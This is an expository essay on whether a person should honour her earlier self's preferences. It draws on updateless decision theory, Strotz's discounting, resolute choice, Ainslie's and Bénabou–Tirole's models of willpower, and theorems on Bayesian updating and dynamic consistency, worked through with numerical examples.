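# Updateless decision theory, dynamic consistency and whether to honour your past self's preferences

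## The question, and three ways an earlier and a later self can disagree

An agent is dynamically consistent when the plan she judges best today still looks best to her at each later time when she has to carry out part of it. According to updateless decision theory, a rational agent keeps to the policy that looked best before her evidence came in. Both ideas bear on an older question about prudence, namely whether a person has any reason to act on preferences she no longer has.

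A woman vows at 20 to give a tenth of her income to a cause for the rest of her life. At 40 she no longer cares about the cause, although nobody has shown her that the money does no good. She has a new project and hopes she will still be pursuing it at 60, though she knows from her own history that she may not want to. A self, or time-slice, is an agent as she is at one time, with the beliefs and preferences she has then. If the woman's 40-year-old self wants her 60-year-old self to heed her, does that give her a reason to heed her 20-year-old self?

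People do make vows like hers. Giving What We Can, a charitable-giving organisation, invites people to pledge at least 10% of their income for life. According to its *2023–2024 Impact evaluation*, only about 30% of pledgers were recording donations with it five years after they began. Recording is voluntary, so some of the others may still give, but its *2025 Impact evaluation* put the rate of loss higher than earlier estimates had. Neither figure shows how many pledgers fell into hardship, how many forgot and how many stopped caring.

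In *What We Owe the Past*, the essayist Austin Chen describes how his Catholic confirmation at 17 committed him to attending Mass every Sunday for the rest of his life. At 27 his relations with the church are more complicated, but he still goes 95 to 98% of the time. He wants himself at 37 to take seriously the commitments he holds now, including a giving pledge. *Taking into account preferences of past selves*, written by a college applicant, considers the same motive and doubts that it would be enough for someone who rarely acts on it. Chen also thinks Mass is worth an hour of his week on its merits, so his attendance is weak evidence that the motive is enough on its own. The case of the woman at 40 is harder because she gets nothing from her old cause.

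### Some decision theory

Decision theorists represent what an agent wants by a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much she values it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Richard Pettigrew, in Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk. The decision depends on how likely rain is and on how much the walker minds getting soaked or carrying an umbrella. Suppose she values a dry walk with free hands at 10, a walk with the umbrella at 8 in any weather, and a soaking at 0. If the chance of rain is 30%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so she does better to take it, which has an expected utility of 8.

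That 30% is her prior, the probability she gives to rain before she looks at the sky. Updating means replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on what she sees, and using those to choose. Suppose that out of 100 such mornings, 60 begin clear and 40 begin dark, and it rains on 3 of the clear ones and 27 of the dark ones. If the sky is clear, the chance of rain falls to 5%, and going without the umbrella is worth 9.5. If the sky is dark, the chance rises to 67.5%, and going without is worth only 3.25.

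She could instead settle the matter the night before by choosing a policy, a rule for what to do after each possible observation. By her prior, always taking the umbrella is worth 8 and never taking it 7. Taking it only under a dark sky is worth 0.40 × 8 + 0.57 × 10 = 8.9, and taking it only under a clear one 6.1. So the best policy has her do what she would do by updating in the morning, and she is dynamically consistent without trying. The two agree because what happens to her on clear mornings depends only on what she does on clear mornings. They can disagree if, say, somebody rewards her on clear mornings for what he predicts she would do on dark ones. An updateless agent acts differently from one who updates in cases like that.

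Decision theorists also disagree about which feature of an act expected utility should measure. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she chooses the act that would be the best news, meaning the one with the highest expected utility conditional on her doing it. The two theories agree in the umbrella case, but they can disagree when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. The vow may be such a case. If the woman heeds her predecessor at 40, that could be a sign that her successor will heed her, whether or not it helps to cause her successor to do so.

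### New information, temptation and value change

According to LessWrong Wiki's *Dynamic inconsistency*, a smoker who quits after learning that cigarettes cause cancer has not been inconsistent. Her beliefs about the outcomes have changed, and she would presumably have kept smoking if someone could have removed the risk. A reader commenting on Chen's essay gave a similar example involving a vow. At 20, Alex vows to give money every month to a charity that supplies play pumps, and at 30 learns that the charity does more harm than good. A short presentation of the evidence would have stopped the younger Alex from making the vow. Both selves want to make the world better, and the vow was a means to that, so they no longer disagree once Alex restates it as a policy of giving unless the charity turns out to do harm.

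Giving What We Can's *How permanent is a giving pledge?* makes roughly these exceptions. It accepts withdrawal when giving would impose extreme costs or when the pledger finds a way to do more good, such as founding a nonprofit that will take all her money, but it does not list ceasing to care as a reason to withdraw.

Temptation works differently. In an example from Pettigrew's *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), it is one o'clock and he would most like to spend five minutes on social media. His second choice is to stay off it altogether, and his last is to spend half an hour on it. He knows that once he has logged on he will rank the half hour first, and that after he logs off his one o'clock ranking will return. At five past one he has learnt nothing unexpected. His ranking has changed because the reward is close, and people discount distant rewards in a way that can reverse their preferences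 as a reward approaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a saver with the same trouble over a longer period. She always plans to save for retirement but, as each chance to save approaches, prefers one more small indulgence.

The woman with the vow fits neither pattern, because her basic wants have changed. She has no new facts about the cause, and her indifference won't pass when she leaves the room. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who has close friends and volunteers at an evening club. He prefers that life to parenthood, but can foresee that if he adopted a child, he would come to prefer being a parent and would keep that preference. Other people's politics drift as they age, for no particular reason. Derek Parfit's young Russian, whose case is quoted in *Parfit and the Russians*, foresees such a change and tries to guard against it. He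 will inherit vast estates in several years and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his socialist ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will hand the land over automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent.

Some economists and philosophers deny that basic wants change. Someone who loves rollercoasters at 20 and steam trains at 90 may have wanted bodily pleasure throughout, but found it in different things as their body aged. If every case were like this, value change would not be a separate problem. Pettigrew objects that it is hard to identify a constant want that would explain both of the reluctant parent's preferences. The vow is also hard to explain this way. At 20, the woman wanted the cause to prosper whatever she got out of it, so she would reject the suggestion that she always wanted a sense of purpose and that the cause used to provide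 it.

A rough test can distinguish the three cases. If the earlier self would agree with the later one after learning everything the later one knows, they differed over information. If she would still disagree, but the later self's preference is temporary, the later self is like a person who is tempted. If the preference lasts, the disagreement comes from a change in values. However, arguments can change what people value as well as what they believe. Another reader of Chen's essay wondered whether Chen at 27 could have talked himself at 17 out of confirmation with a short presentation. If he could have, the boy might have lacked some facts or might have been open to conversion, and the test does not settle which.

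In *Taking into account preferences of past selves*, the college applicant fears that four years among people bound for consulting or finance will change what he wants. He asks what he should do if he meets a really convincing argument that consulting is best. His answer is to let his beliefs change freely and to bind his later self, if at all, only to standards for choosing what to want. He concedes that those standards might change too.

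These differences matter because a remedy for one kind of disagreement can be useless or harmful for another. Pettigrew could install an app that throws him off social media after five minutes. This would be a commitment in the strict sense, a step by which an earlier self makes a later act certain or changes its payoffs, and by half past one he would be glad of it if the app was cheap. If Alex's vow were backed by the same kind of commitment, the money would go on doing harm, which the 20-year-old Alex would have hated. If the woman's vow were, the money would reach the cause, but she may never be glad of it, because her younger self would have overruled her. A giving pledge does not bind the pledger in this way, since Giving What We Can's *Is a giving pledge legally binding?* makes clear that it is not a contract and that the pledger can revoke it.

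Trusting the later self because she has seen more is no better as a general rule. It is right for Alex, but it would be ruinous for the saver, and it does not settle the woman's case, because her twenty extra years have not taught her that the cause is a bad one. As Pettigrew observes, people readily side with the earlier self against temptation, but much less readily when the change is lasting and profound.

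So an argument that works for the saver may not work for the vow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mainly discusses agents whose own choices serve their lasting concerns badly, and allows that inconsistency may be inevitable in someone so transformed that she has no such concerns. The woman at 40 need not have changed that much, and may still share a great deal with her younger self. But they no longer share the cause, so an appeal to lasting concerns needs a further premise to apply to her.

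### What it might mean to honour an earlier self

People speak of honouring a plan, a promise and a wish, and these come apart in the woman's case.

Carrying out a plan means doing what one decided earlier because one decided it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Bratman holds that there is a general rational pressure to stick to a plan so long as there is no problem with it. That pressure would apply to the woman if she still cared about the cause and merely felt like reconsidering whether a tenth was the right share. But plans serve ends, and no longer caring about the end seems to be the sort of problem that removes the pressure.

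A vow is also something like a promise to oneself, and philosophers disagree about whether such promises bind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* presents the modern case against them, which comes from Marcus Singer. If Ann has a duty to Ben, then Ben has a right against Ann, which he can give up to release her. If she had a duty to herself, she could release herself from it, but nobody can release herself from an obligation. Singer concludes that nobody has duties to herself, and that a promise to oneself is only a firm resolve described as a promise. Hobbes argued similarly that sovereigns are not bound by their own laws, because "he is free, that can be free when he will."

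Connie Rosati replies that the power to release someone from an obligation does not end the obligation until it is used. Ben could release Ann at any moment, but she is bound until he does, and the same goes for a woman who has not yet released herself. This makes self-promises coherent, but it gives the cause little protection, since at 40 she can release herself whenever she likes. Kyle Fruh suggests that releasing herself easily might still show a lack of moral fibre, which would be a fault in her character but would leave open what she owes the cause. In Janis Schaab's example, someone promises herself to save for a laptop, then gets a raise and can afford it at once. Release seems quite proper there, but the raise is new information, and the woman at 40 has none.

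Perhaps only the 20-year-old could release her, and the 20-year-old is gone. Some have thought that promises to the dying bind in this way, because the only person who could waive them no longer exists. Muñoz, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites, objects that a deathbed promise has no one-person equivalent. Viewing a life as a series of selves may not make the vow an equivalent, because if the two selves are so distinct that the older cannot speak for the younger, it is hard to see how the younger could have promised on the older one's behalf. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit 1973) similarly concludes that past commitments may bind a later self less as its psychological connections to the earlier self weaken.

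She can also give some weight to the wish itself, knowing that she no longer has it. In *Prudence*, Bricker (2014) builds this into his notion of a prudent person, who acts to get what he wants, has wanted or will want, though he leaves aside whether it is rational to be prudent. In Pettigrew's more exact version, the deciding self uses a weighted average of her own utilities and those of her other selves. Suppose the 20-year-old values giving this year at 10 and not giving at 0, while the 40-year-old values giving at 0 and keeping the money at 4. Suppose also that these numbers lie on one scale, which is a large assumption. If only these two selves count and the earlier one has weight *w*, giving scores 10*w* and keeping scores 4(1 − *w*), so she gives if *w* is above 2/7, or about 29%. With a smaller weight she keeps the money, but she still honours her earlier self in that the old wish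 counts for something.

One reason to set *w* above zero, which Pettigrew suggests in Open for Debate, is that a person may owe a debt to past selves whose sacrifices put her where she is. Chen thinks the obligation is real but limited, and looks for ways to meet it that take little time, such as an hour a week. One of his readers answers that past selves are "informative, not normative".

The woman's hope for her own project is another candidate. It would have to support giving weight to a wish that her later self no longer has, because she needs her later self to do that. A 60-year-old who carried out plans only while she saw no problem with them, or kept promises to herself only until she chose to release herself, could drop the project on the day she lost interest in it.

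## Planning when your preferences will reverse

The woman at 40 cannot consult her 60-year-old self and has few ways to control her. Economists have mostly studied an easier version of this problem, in which the later preference is temporary and the earlier self can foresee it, as with the saver who always prefers one more indulgence. If something gives the saver a reason to stick to her plan after her preference has changed, it might also give the woman a reason to keep her vow.

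### When a plan survives reconsideration

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), the economist Strotz imagined a person who plans how to spend a fixed stock of wealth over the coming years and can revise the plan whenever she likes. He asked when she would continue to approve of the plan. He assumed that she knows exactly what is coming, so new information never changes her mind.

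Strotz also separated two reasons for giving a future pleasure more or less weight. Someone may care especially about drinking champagne next 26 September because it is her birthday, which is as good a reason in March as in August. Or she may care about it more as the day gets closer. In his model the date can affect how much she enjoys something, but the discount depends only on the delay.

D(n) is the weight she gives to a reward n days away, relative to the same reward today, so D(0) is 1. On Monday she weighs Friday against Thursday in the ratio D(4)/D(3), but on Thursday the ratio is D(1)/D(0). For her to divide things between the two days as she planned, these ratios must be equal, and the same must hold for every other pair of days. So each extra day of delay must multiply the weight by the same number k, which makes D(n) = k^n. This is exponential discounting. Strotz proved that with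 any other discount on delay, she will sometimes abandon a plan even though everything has gone as she expected.

An exponential discounter can be impatient without her preferences reversing. Suppose she must choose between 100 on day 10 and 150 on day 11. If her daily discount factor k is 0.9, the rewards are worth 100 and 135 to her on day 10, and she has wanted the 150 all along. If k is 0.6, they are worth 100 and 90 on day 10, and on day 0 they were worth about 0.60 and 0.54. She prefers the 100 on both days, so she never plans to wait and then changes her mind.

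Now suppose she multiplies every reward after today by 0.6, whether it comes tomorrow or next year. On day 0 the 100 is worth 60 to her and the 150 is worth 90, so she plans to wait for the 150, and she still plans to on day 9. On day 10 the 100 is available immediately and worth the full 100, while the 150 is a day away and still worth 90, so she takes the 100. Her preference reverses because she discounted both rewards equally until day 10, when the discount stopped applying to the 100.

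Whether she reverses also depends on the sizes of the rewards. If the larger one were 200, it would be worth 120 to her on day 10 and she would keep to her plan. She reverses only when it is between 100 and about 167.

Real discounting is smoother than this, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments suggesting that it often produces the same reversal in people and other animals. Strotz had only everyday evidence, such as the US Army's practice of attracting volunteers with a furlough that began on the day they enlisted. This suited men who wanted the discipline of army life, but not immediately.

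### Four responses

The responses to a foreseeable reversal differ most clearly when the plan requires a sacrifice at the start. Suppose that, to qualify for either reward, she must spend day 0 on a dull chore, which she values at −70.

A naive chooser makes the plan she likes best and assumes she will follow it. On day 0 she does the chore, giving up 70 because she expects 90 in return. On day 10 she takes the 100 instead, which she valued at only 60 on day 0, so by her day 0 preferences she has lost 10. Strotz calls people like this spendthrifts. He thought their mistake was failing to allow for the fact that they would later disobey their plans, and he saw nothing plainly irrational in the reversal itself.

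A sophisticated chooser predicts what her later selves will do and picks the best plan among those they will carry out. She sees that the chore would actually get her 60, so she skips it and gets nothing. That is better than losing 10, but she has given up a plan worth 20 that nobody was preventing her from carrying out. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, gives an everyday example. Someone wants to watch one episode of a television show in her coffee break, but knows that after one she will want another. If she is sophisticated, she watches none, although at every moment she prefers one episode to none.

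Commitment is a third possibility. On day 0 she could instruct a trustee to collect the 150 on day 11 and hand it over, less a fee of 20. The remaining 130 is worth 78 to her on day 0, so she is 8 better off. She would agree to any fee up to about 33. A fine for taking the 100 might be cheaper. Any fine over 10 would deter her if she had to pay it on the spot, so she would never pay it.

Commitment also reduces flexibility. If she falls ill on day 10 and needs money for a doctor, the trustee will still make her wait. Strotz thought people do not bind themselves more often because they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities they will have. He bound himself in a small way by having his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest he could have used.

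The economist Schelling describes many devices of this kind in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982). He knows that he will watch the late movie if his hotel room has a television, so he asks for a room without one, and would even pay extra for it. But he points out that the law gives people little help in binding themselves. He could not legally oblige a weight-loss camp to hold him once he asked to leave. Enlisting in the army is different, because the army has its own interest in keeping him. A promise to himself has no legal standing, for much the same reason Singer gives for denying it moral standing. So people who want to bind themselves usually need an obstacle or somebody else's cooperation, as Parfit's Russian needed his wife's.

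The philosopher Edward McClennen defends a fourth response, resolute choice. A resolute chooser adopts the plan she likes best at the outset and later carries it out because she adopted it. She does the chore, turns down the 100 on day 10 and collects the 150 on day 11, without a trustee or a fee. By her day-0 standards she gains 20, more than any of the other choosers. But on day 10 she passes up something she then values at 100 for something she then values at 90.

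| Response | What she receives | Value on day 0, less the chore | Value on day 10, with the chore behind her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 100 on day 10 | −10 | 100 |
| Sophisticated | nothing, and no chore | 0 | 0 |
| Commitment | 130 on day 11 | 8 | 78 |
| Resolute | 150 on day 11 | 20 | 90 |

The day-10 self would most like her predecessor to have been naive, so anyone who calls the naive outcome the worst is siding with the self who made the plan. Schelling came to doubt that he could justify taking sides. He begins with Captain Ahab, whose shipmates hold him down while the blacksmith cauterizes the stump of his leg, although Ahab begs them to stop. Schelling at first thought this an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would have thanked them afterwards. Then he noticed that he was saying so without facing the hot iron himself. He concluded that he had no way of weighing Ahab's pain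 against his life and was just on the side of the Ahab who wanted to live. Strotz compares a person over time to a family of brothers who take turns controlling an estate, and doubts that it is meaningful to ask what such a person wants overall.

Schelling thinks preferences can change without setting a person's earlier and later selves against each other. After breakfast he has no appetite for dinner, but he still plans a good one because he wants his evening tastes to decide what he eats then. People usually defer to their later selves in this way without a struggle. The saver doesn't, and neither does the 40-year-old who hopes her project will outlast her interest in it.

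### Whether resolve gives the later self a reason

If resolute choice is rational, an earlier self can give a later one a reason to follow a plan simply by making it. That would help the case of the woman's 20-year-old self a good deal, since she only made a resolution. But Strotz held that it is not rational to obey a plan just because it was once the best one.

As Thoma reconstructs it, McClennen's argument for resolve is that it benefits every self involved. With the chore in the story, the day-0 self gets 20 from resolve, 0 from sophistication and 8 from commitment. The day-10 self gets 90, 0 and 78 respectively. Both selves do better from resolve than from sophistication, so each has a reason to cooperate.

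But that benefit depends on the chore. Without it, a sophisticated agent does nothing on day 0 and takes the 100 on day 10, which she then prefers to waiting. David Gauthier, another defender of resolve, faces the same difficulty. His test for someone about to carry out a resolution is whether she will do at least as well as if she had never made one. If there is a chore, she passes, because without a resolution she would have skipped it and got nothing. If there is no chore, she would have got the 100 without a resolution, so she fails the test and need not wait. Yet on day 10 she is choosing between the same two rewards in both cases, and any chore is already done. It would be strange if a past day's work settled whether she ought to wait.

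Gauthier's more general idea is that a rational person acts on whatever way of deliberating serves her best, even when a particular act it requires does not. He illustrates this with Hume's example of two farmers. One farmer's field ripens first, and his neighbour will help him harvest it only if he expects help in return. Once his own field is harvested, the first farmer would rather not return the favour. But if he could be counted on to return it, they would harvest both fields together, which he prefers to working alone, both before and after his own harvest. Thoma replies that the farmer, unlike the tempted person, can judge his way of deliberating by a preference that stays the same. On day 10, the tempted person thinks the best way of deliberating is one that had her do the chore and now has her take the 100.

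Gauthier answers that even on day 10, she may want to wait the next time such a choice comes up. Suppose she will face the same choice again on day 20. On day 10, she values the 100 from that second choice at 60 and the 150 at 90. If she gives in both times she gets 100 + 60 = 160, and if she waits both times she gets 90 + 90 = 180. So a habit of waiting seems to serve her better, even by the standards she has while tempted. Thoma points out that a habit of waiting with an exception for today would serve her better still, at 100 + 90 = 190. Her preferences so far don't rule out this exception.

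McClennen's appeal to cooperation faces a different objection, which depends on how separate the selves are. If they are like different people, the day-10 self never agreed to anything, because she did not exist when her predecessor made the plan. Thoma compares her to a farmer who comes back from a break to find that a neighbour has finished the harvest for him unasked. He may owe some thanks, but it's hard to see why it would be irrational not to repay the work. If instead the selves are one person who has changed her mind, her new preference replaces the old one. A farmer who promised to help a neighbour has no reason to insist on helping once the neighbour would rather work alone.

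The woman's vow fares badly on either view, since her 40-year-old self either never agreed to it or has changed her mind.

Bratman's argument for sticking to plans partly avoids these objections. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks a planner should take seriously how she will see things when the plan is complete. If the woman in the example takes the 100, she will presumably regret it by day 12, when the wait for the 150 would be over, and that regret counts against taking it. This seems right for temptation, but the reason comes from her later self's attitude, not from her earlier self's plan. The argument also gives little reason to keep the vow, since the woman who drops the cause at 40 may well not regret it at 60.

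Thoma suggests a simpler explanation of why waiting can be rational. Someone's preference between two outcomes can misrepresent her more basic desires. If the day-10 self really wants the larger sum, and her preference for the 100 is distorted by its closeness, she should wait because waiting gets her what she wants. She would have the same reason to wait if she had never made a plan. This explanation would apply to the vow only if the woman's indifference were a mistake about her own desires, and the case as described gives no sign of that.

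Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle is a purer test of resolve. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day. She will be paid before it is time to drink, and she keeps the money whether or not she drinks. Gauthier and McClennen hold that she should form the intention and then drink. Many philosophers find this hard to believe, because by the afternoon drinking would only make her ill. Anyone who shares their doubt needs another explanation of why a later self should stick to a plan she no longer likes.

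### Lapses as evidence

Thoma's objection to a habit of waiting relied on making an exception for today. But the exception might change what happens on day 20, and the psychiatrist George Ainslie built a theory of willpower on that possibility. The essay *On Defecting On Yourself* retells his example of a sober alcoholic who is close to relapse. The alcoholic would most like to have one last binge tonight and be sober from tomorrow. But after the binge, he will find it harder to believe that he will stop tomorrow, since tomorrow's self will be much like tonight's. If he gives up hope of stopping, he has no reason to go through the misery of trying.

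In the numerical example, giving in on day 10 gains her 10. If it leads her to give in on day 20 as well, she loses 30. So she should wait if giving in would lower her chance of waiting next time by more than about 33 percentage points. With four more such choices ahead, she has 120 at stake, so it is enough if giving in would lower her chance of waiting by a little over 8 percentage points in each. Ainslie calls personal rules "promises to cooperate with the individual's own subsequent motivational states", and thinks of willpower as a bargain among those states. In the example, she waits today because she expects her later selves to give in if she doesn't.

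Some experimental evidence supports this. Kirby and Guastello first found, for each participant, a pair of sums that produced a reversal. The participant preferred the smaller sum today to the larger one in six days, but preferred the larger one when both were delayed by another ten days. They then offered the same immediate choice again, but told participants that it would come up four more times at ten-day intervals and that they could choose differently each time. A third of the participants switched to the larger, later sum. Among those who were also told that their present choice was the best indication of their later ones, 46% switched, although the sample was too small to show that the hint made the difference. The experiment doesn't show whether participants thought that giving in would influence their later choices or only be a sign of them.

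It is not obvious why giving in should influence later choices. Suppose the woman in the example knows that the choice will come up five times, and knows exactly how she discounts. On the last occasion she has no later choices to protect, so she takes the 100. On the fourth she can foresee this and knows that holding out won't prevent it, so she takes the 100 then as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier choice, back to day 10, so she never keeps the bargain. If the series has no definite end, the bargain can hold, but so can countless other patterns, including one in which she always gives in.

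Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, find Ainslie elusive on this point and offer their own explanation. They suppose that people don't know how strong their wills are. A person discovers this during a craving, but afterwards she cannot accurately recall how strong the craving felt. She may remember what she did, so she uses her past actions to judge whether a difficult project is worth starting.

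Their model covers two periods, say Saturday and Sunday. Each morning she can idle, which is worth 4, or start some work. By the afternoon she will badly want to stop. Stopping early is worth 6, while finishing is worth 20, minus 8 for the discomfort. She overrates whatever is immediate, so in the morning idling seems worth 8. In the afternoon the discomfort of finishing seems like 10 if her will is strong and 15 if it is weak. Leaving discomfort aside, finishing is worth 14 more than stopping, so on Sunday, with no later days to consider, she finishes only if her will is strong. On Sunday morning she therefore expects 12 from starting if her will is strong and 6 if it is weak, so she starts only if she thinks the chance of a strong will is at least a third.

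Suppose she begins the weekend with at least that much confidence, and on Saturday afternoon discovers that her will is weak. Finishing looks worse by 1 than stopping. But if she stops and remembers it, she will know on Sunday that her will is weak and will idle, which is worth 4 from Saturday's point of view. If she finishes, she will not know this on Sunday and will start work, which is worth 6 even though she will give up in the afternoon. If the chance of her remembering a lapse is more than half, the expected gain from this difference of 2 exceeds the 1 she loses by finishing, so she finishes.

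This reason is causal, because she will remember on Sunday what she did on Saturday, and that memory will affect what she believes and so what she does. If she were sure to forget, giving in would do no harm on Sunday and she would stop. The reason would also disappear if she could remember the craving itself, because finishing would then hide nothing from her. The model also explains why Thoma's exception for today is hard to make, because the tempted self can decide that today doesn't count but cannot make sure that her successor will agree.

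Bénabou and Tirole also find that reputation with oneself can do harm. Strict parents who force a child to behave well may leave her with less self-control as an adult, because she learns nothing about her will from choices she did not make. Someone with little confidence in herself may start to treat every small decision as a test of character. She then works, saves or diets long after it has stopped doing her any good, because she cannot tell a sensible exception from an excuse. Some people seem to guard against this. In experiments by Kivetz and Simonson, about a quarter of the participants chose a massage or a gourmet meal as their prize over at least as much in cash, explaining that they would only have spent the cash on things like rent. A woman who kept paying for a cause that no longer mattered to her, afraid of what stopping would show about her, might have a rule that had become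 too rigid in this way.

*Identities as Schelling Fences for Embedded Agents* (2026) briefly describes a related model by de Font-Reaulx (2025). A "day" self makes commitments that a "night" self has to carry out, and the night self does so to build a reputation over many rounds. For this to work, de Font-Reaulx assumes the same two selves return in every round, although each round represents a different day. That assumption fits Schelling's smoker, whose craving self returns every evening and has to live with the arrangements his other self makes, but it doesn't fit the woman, because her 20-year-old self won't return.

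### Selves that distrust one another

The same essay presents a model in which selves who want the same thing still fail to get it. The agent faces the same choice repeatedly. Each self is a rule that determines the present choice from the record of all earlier ones. All the selves share a single reward, the exponentially discounted sum of the values of every choice in the sequence. Each self has beliefs about the rules her successors will follow. She is locally rational if, given those beliefs, she could not raise the expected reward by following a different rule while all the other selves kept to theirs. The agent is locally rational if all her selves are. This is a version over time of a Nash equilibrium, in which no player in a game can do better by changing only her own strategy.

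The essay gives the informal example of Dean, who thinks of himself as a hard worker and stays up late every night. He would get more done if he slept. But he doesn't believe that tomorrow's self will use a good night's sleep to work hard, so he keeps up his streak of late nights.

Suppose, in a case like Dean's, that a day of sensible hours is worth 2, a day of late work 1 and a day of giving up 0, and that each day of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. Suppose also that every self works late if all the earlier ones did and gives up otherwise, and that every self knows this. A self who works late can expect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. If she keeps sensible hours, she gets 2 today and nothing afterwards. So she is right to work late, and so is each later self, although sensible hours every day would have been worth 20 to each of them.

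These selves meet Strotz's condition because they discount exponentially. They agree about which plan is best, so a trustee would have no conflicting preferences to restrain. They don't follow that plan because of what each expects the others to do if she breaks the streak.

However, the pattern depends on a threat that the selves would have no reason to carry out. If one self broke the streak, the next could give up for 0 or keep sensible hours for 2. If her successors are going to give up anyway, she should take the 2. No bad pattern is possible here if every self would do what is best after any record, and knows that her successors would too. Let v be the lowest total that such selves could end up with. Any of them can take 2 today, and what follows is then worth at least 0.9v. So v is at least 2 + 0.9v, and therefore at least 20, which is the highest total possible.

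*Identities as Schelling Fences for Embedded Agents* acknowledges the problem with the threat. It replies that people do carry out punishments that bring them no benefit, and that a person whose self-image was one of complete distrust might really punish herself forever. That seems possible, but then she would be acting on her self-image, and it would no longer be true that she cares only about the shared reward. The essay also conjectures, without proof, that a better self-image could replace all this calculation. For example, a recovering alcoholic may refuse a drink because she sees herself as someone who doesn't drink, without forecasting how a lapse would affect her later choices.

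People can distrust their past selves as well as their future ones. *On Defecting On Yourself* describes its author's habit of sometimes rechecking all his earlier work as if a stranger had done it. When the working day ends, he can rest, as his past self planned, or work on just this once and return to the plan tomorrow. He reports that he gets more done when he keeps to the plan, because each departure makes it harder to believe that his future selves will keep to theirs. This is close to the reason the woman is looking for, since he defers to an earlier self to keep the trust of later ones. But he and his earlier self want the same work done, so he only has to trust that the plan was competent. The woman could trust her 20-year-old self's competence completely and still not care about the cause.

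If she gives up the cause at 40, she will probably remember doing so at 60. But dropping it would not be a failure of will of the sort that Bénabou and Tirole describe. She isn't craving anything, and on the day she stops giving she may be as good as ever at finishing what she cares about. Her memory would be evidence that she lets go of vows once they have stopped mattering to her. That might make her doubt, at 60, that her 80-year-old self will carry out any plan she makes. It would motivate her to continue the 40-year-old's project only if she had some further plan to protect and enough years left for her reputation with herself to matter, so it would not motivate her near the end of her life.

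## How updateless decision theory chooses a policy before the evidence comes in

Updateless decision theory (UDT) offers a reason to keep to a plan. Unlike the wish to preserve a reputation with oneself, this reason could apply even to the last choice of an agent's life.

### The rule

Let w stand for a possible world, meaning one way that everything outside the agent's control might be. P(w) is the prior probability she gives to w, and U(w, π) is how much she values what happens in w if her policy is π. An updateless agent chooses the π that maximises

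Σ_w P(w) · U(w, π),

where Σ_w means adding up over all the worlds. When she observes o, she performs π(o), the act that π assigns to that observation. The observation tells her which part of the policy applies, but she goes on weighing the worlds by P. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes the ideal agent as the one with the best mapping from observations to actions, judged by her prior beliefs.

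An agent who updates waits for the observation and then chooses the act a that maximises

Σ_w P(w | o) · U(w, a).

Worlds in which she would have observed something else now have probability 0, so nothing that happens in them affects her choice.

### When updating gives the same answer

The walker deciding whether to take an umbrella did equally well by either rule. The same is true in any case that meets two conditions. What she observes in a world must not depend on her policy, so that each world w comes with a fixed observation o(w). And what she gets in w must depend only on what the policy has her do after o(w), whatever it would have had her do after observing something else. U(w, π) then reduces to u(w, π(o(w))), and she can group the worlds by observation:

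Σ_w P(w) · U(w, π) = Σ_o P(o) · [ Σ_w P(w | o) · u(w, π(o)) ].

The bracket for o contains only one part of the policy, the act π(o), so changing what she would do after any other observation doesn't affect it. She can therefore maximise the whole sum by maximising each bracket separately, and the act that maximises the bracket for o is the one an updating agent chooses after observing o. For the walker, the maximum values of the brackets are 9.5 and 8, so the value of her best policy is 0.6 × 9.5 + 0.4 × 8 = 8.9.

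The proof doesn't cover observations with a prior probability of zero, since her acts after those add nothing to the sum. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) applies the same argument to statisticians, who choose a rule for turning data into decisions before they see the data. If a rule has the highest expected utility under some prior, its decisions are also best under the updated probabilities after almost every possible set of data. Rules chosen for their worst-case performance have no such guarantee. The paper finds that some of these rules recommend medical or social treatments that are hard to justify once the data are in.

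Economists also have a result in the other direction, that only updating is consistent. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, review the theorem and credit it to Ghirardato (2002). It concerns an agent who ranks acts by expected utility both before and after she learns which of several mutually exclusive events has occurred. An act is any assignment of outcomes to states of the world. Given some technical conditions, she is dynamically consistent if and only if she updates by Bayes's rule. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) also credits Ghirardato with showing that this is the only dynamically consistent way to update.

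To see why, suppose that on clear mornings the walker can accept a bet that pays her x if it stays dry and costs her y if it rains. The night before, a plan to accept on clear mornings is worth 0.57x − 0.03y to her, so she wants to accept whenever x is more than y/19. In the morning she gives rain some probability r, and wants to accept whenever x is more than y × r/(1 − r). Her plan and her morning choice agree on every such bet only if r is 5%, the conditional probability of rain under a clear sky. If she ignored the sky and stuck to 30%, she would turn down many bets she had planned to accept.

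The theorem does not guarantee that she interprets the evidence correctly, since she may have her own view of how it came about. Noor and Yang give the example of an email in which a colleague asks for money. Such requests are so rare that someone may suspect a scam and trust the email less than if she took it at face value. She can still be applying Bayes's rule while allowing that the email might not be from her colleague.

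The paper's new theorem identifies when an agent takes a source entirely at its word, meaning that her updated beliefs exactly match the source's stated reliability. If there are at least four states and her utility function is the same before and after the signal, this happens if and only if her choices satisfy five axioms. The axiom that expresses complete trust requires her reaction to a signal to stay the same if the signal becomes rarer in every state by the same factor. A person who grows suspicious of the email because it is so unusual violates this axiom.

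Ghirardato's result that dynamically consistent agents should update does not rule out UDT. In his framework, an act's payoff depends on the state of the world and never on what the agent would have done after some other observation. In all the cases that motivate UDT, the payoff can depend on this, because somebody can predict what the agent would do.

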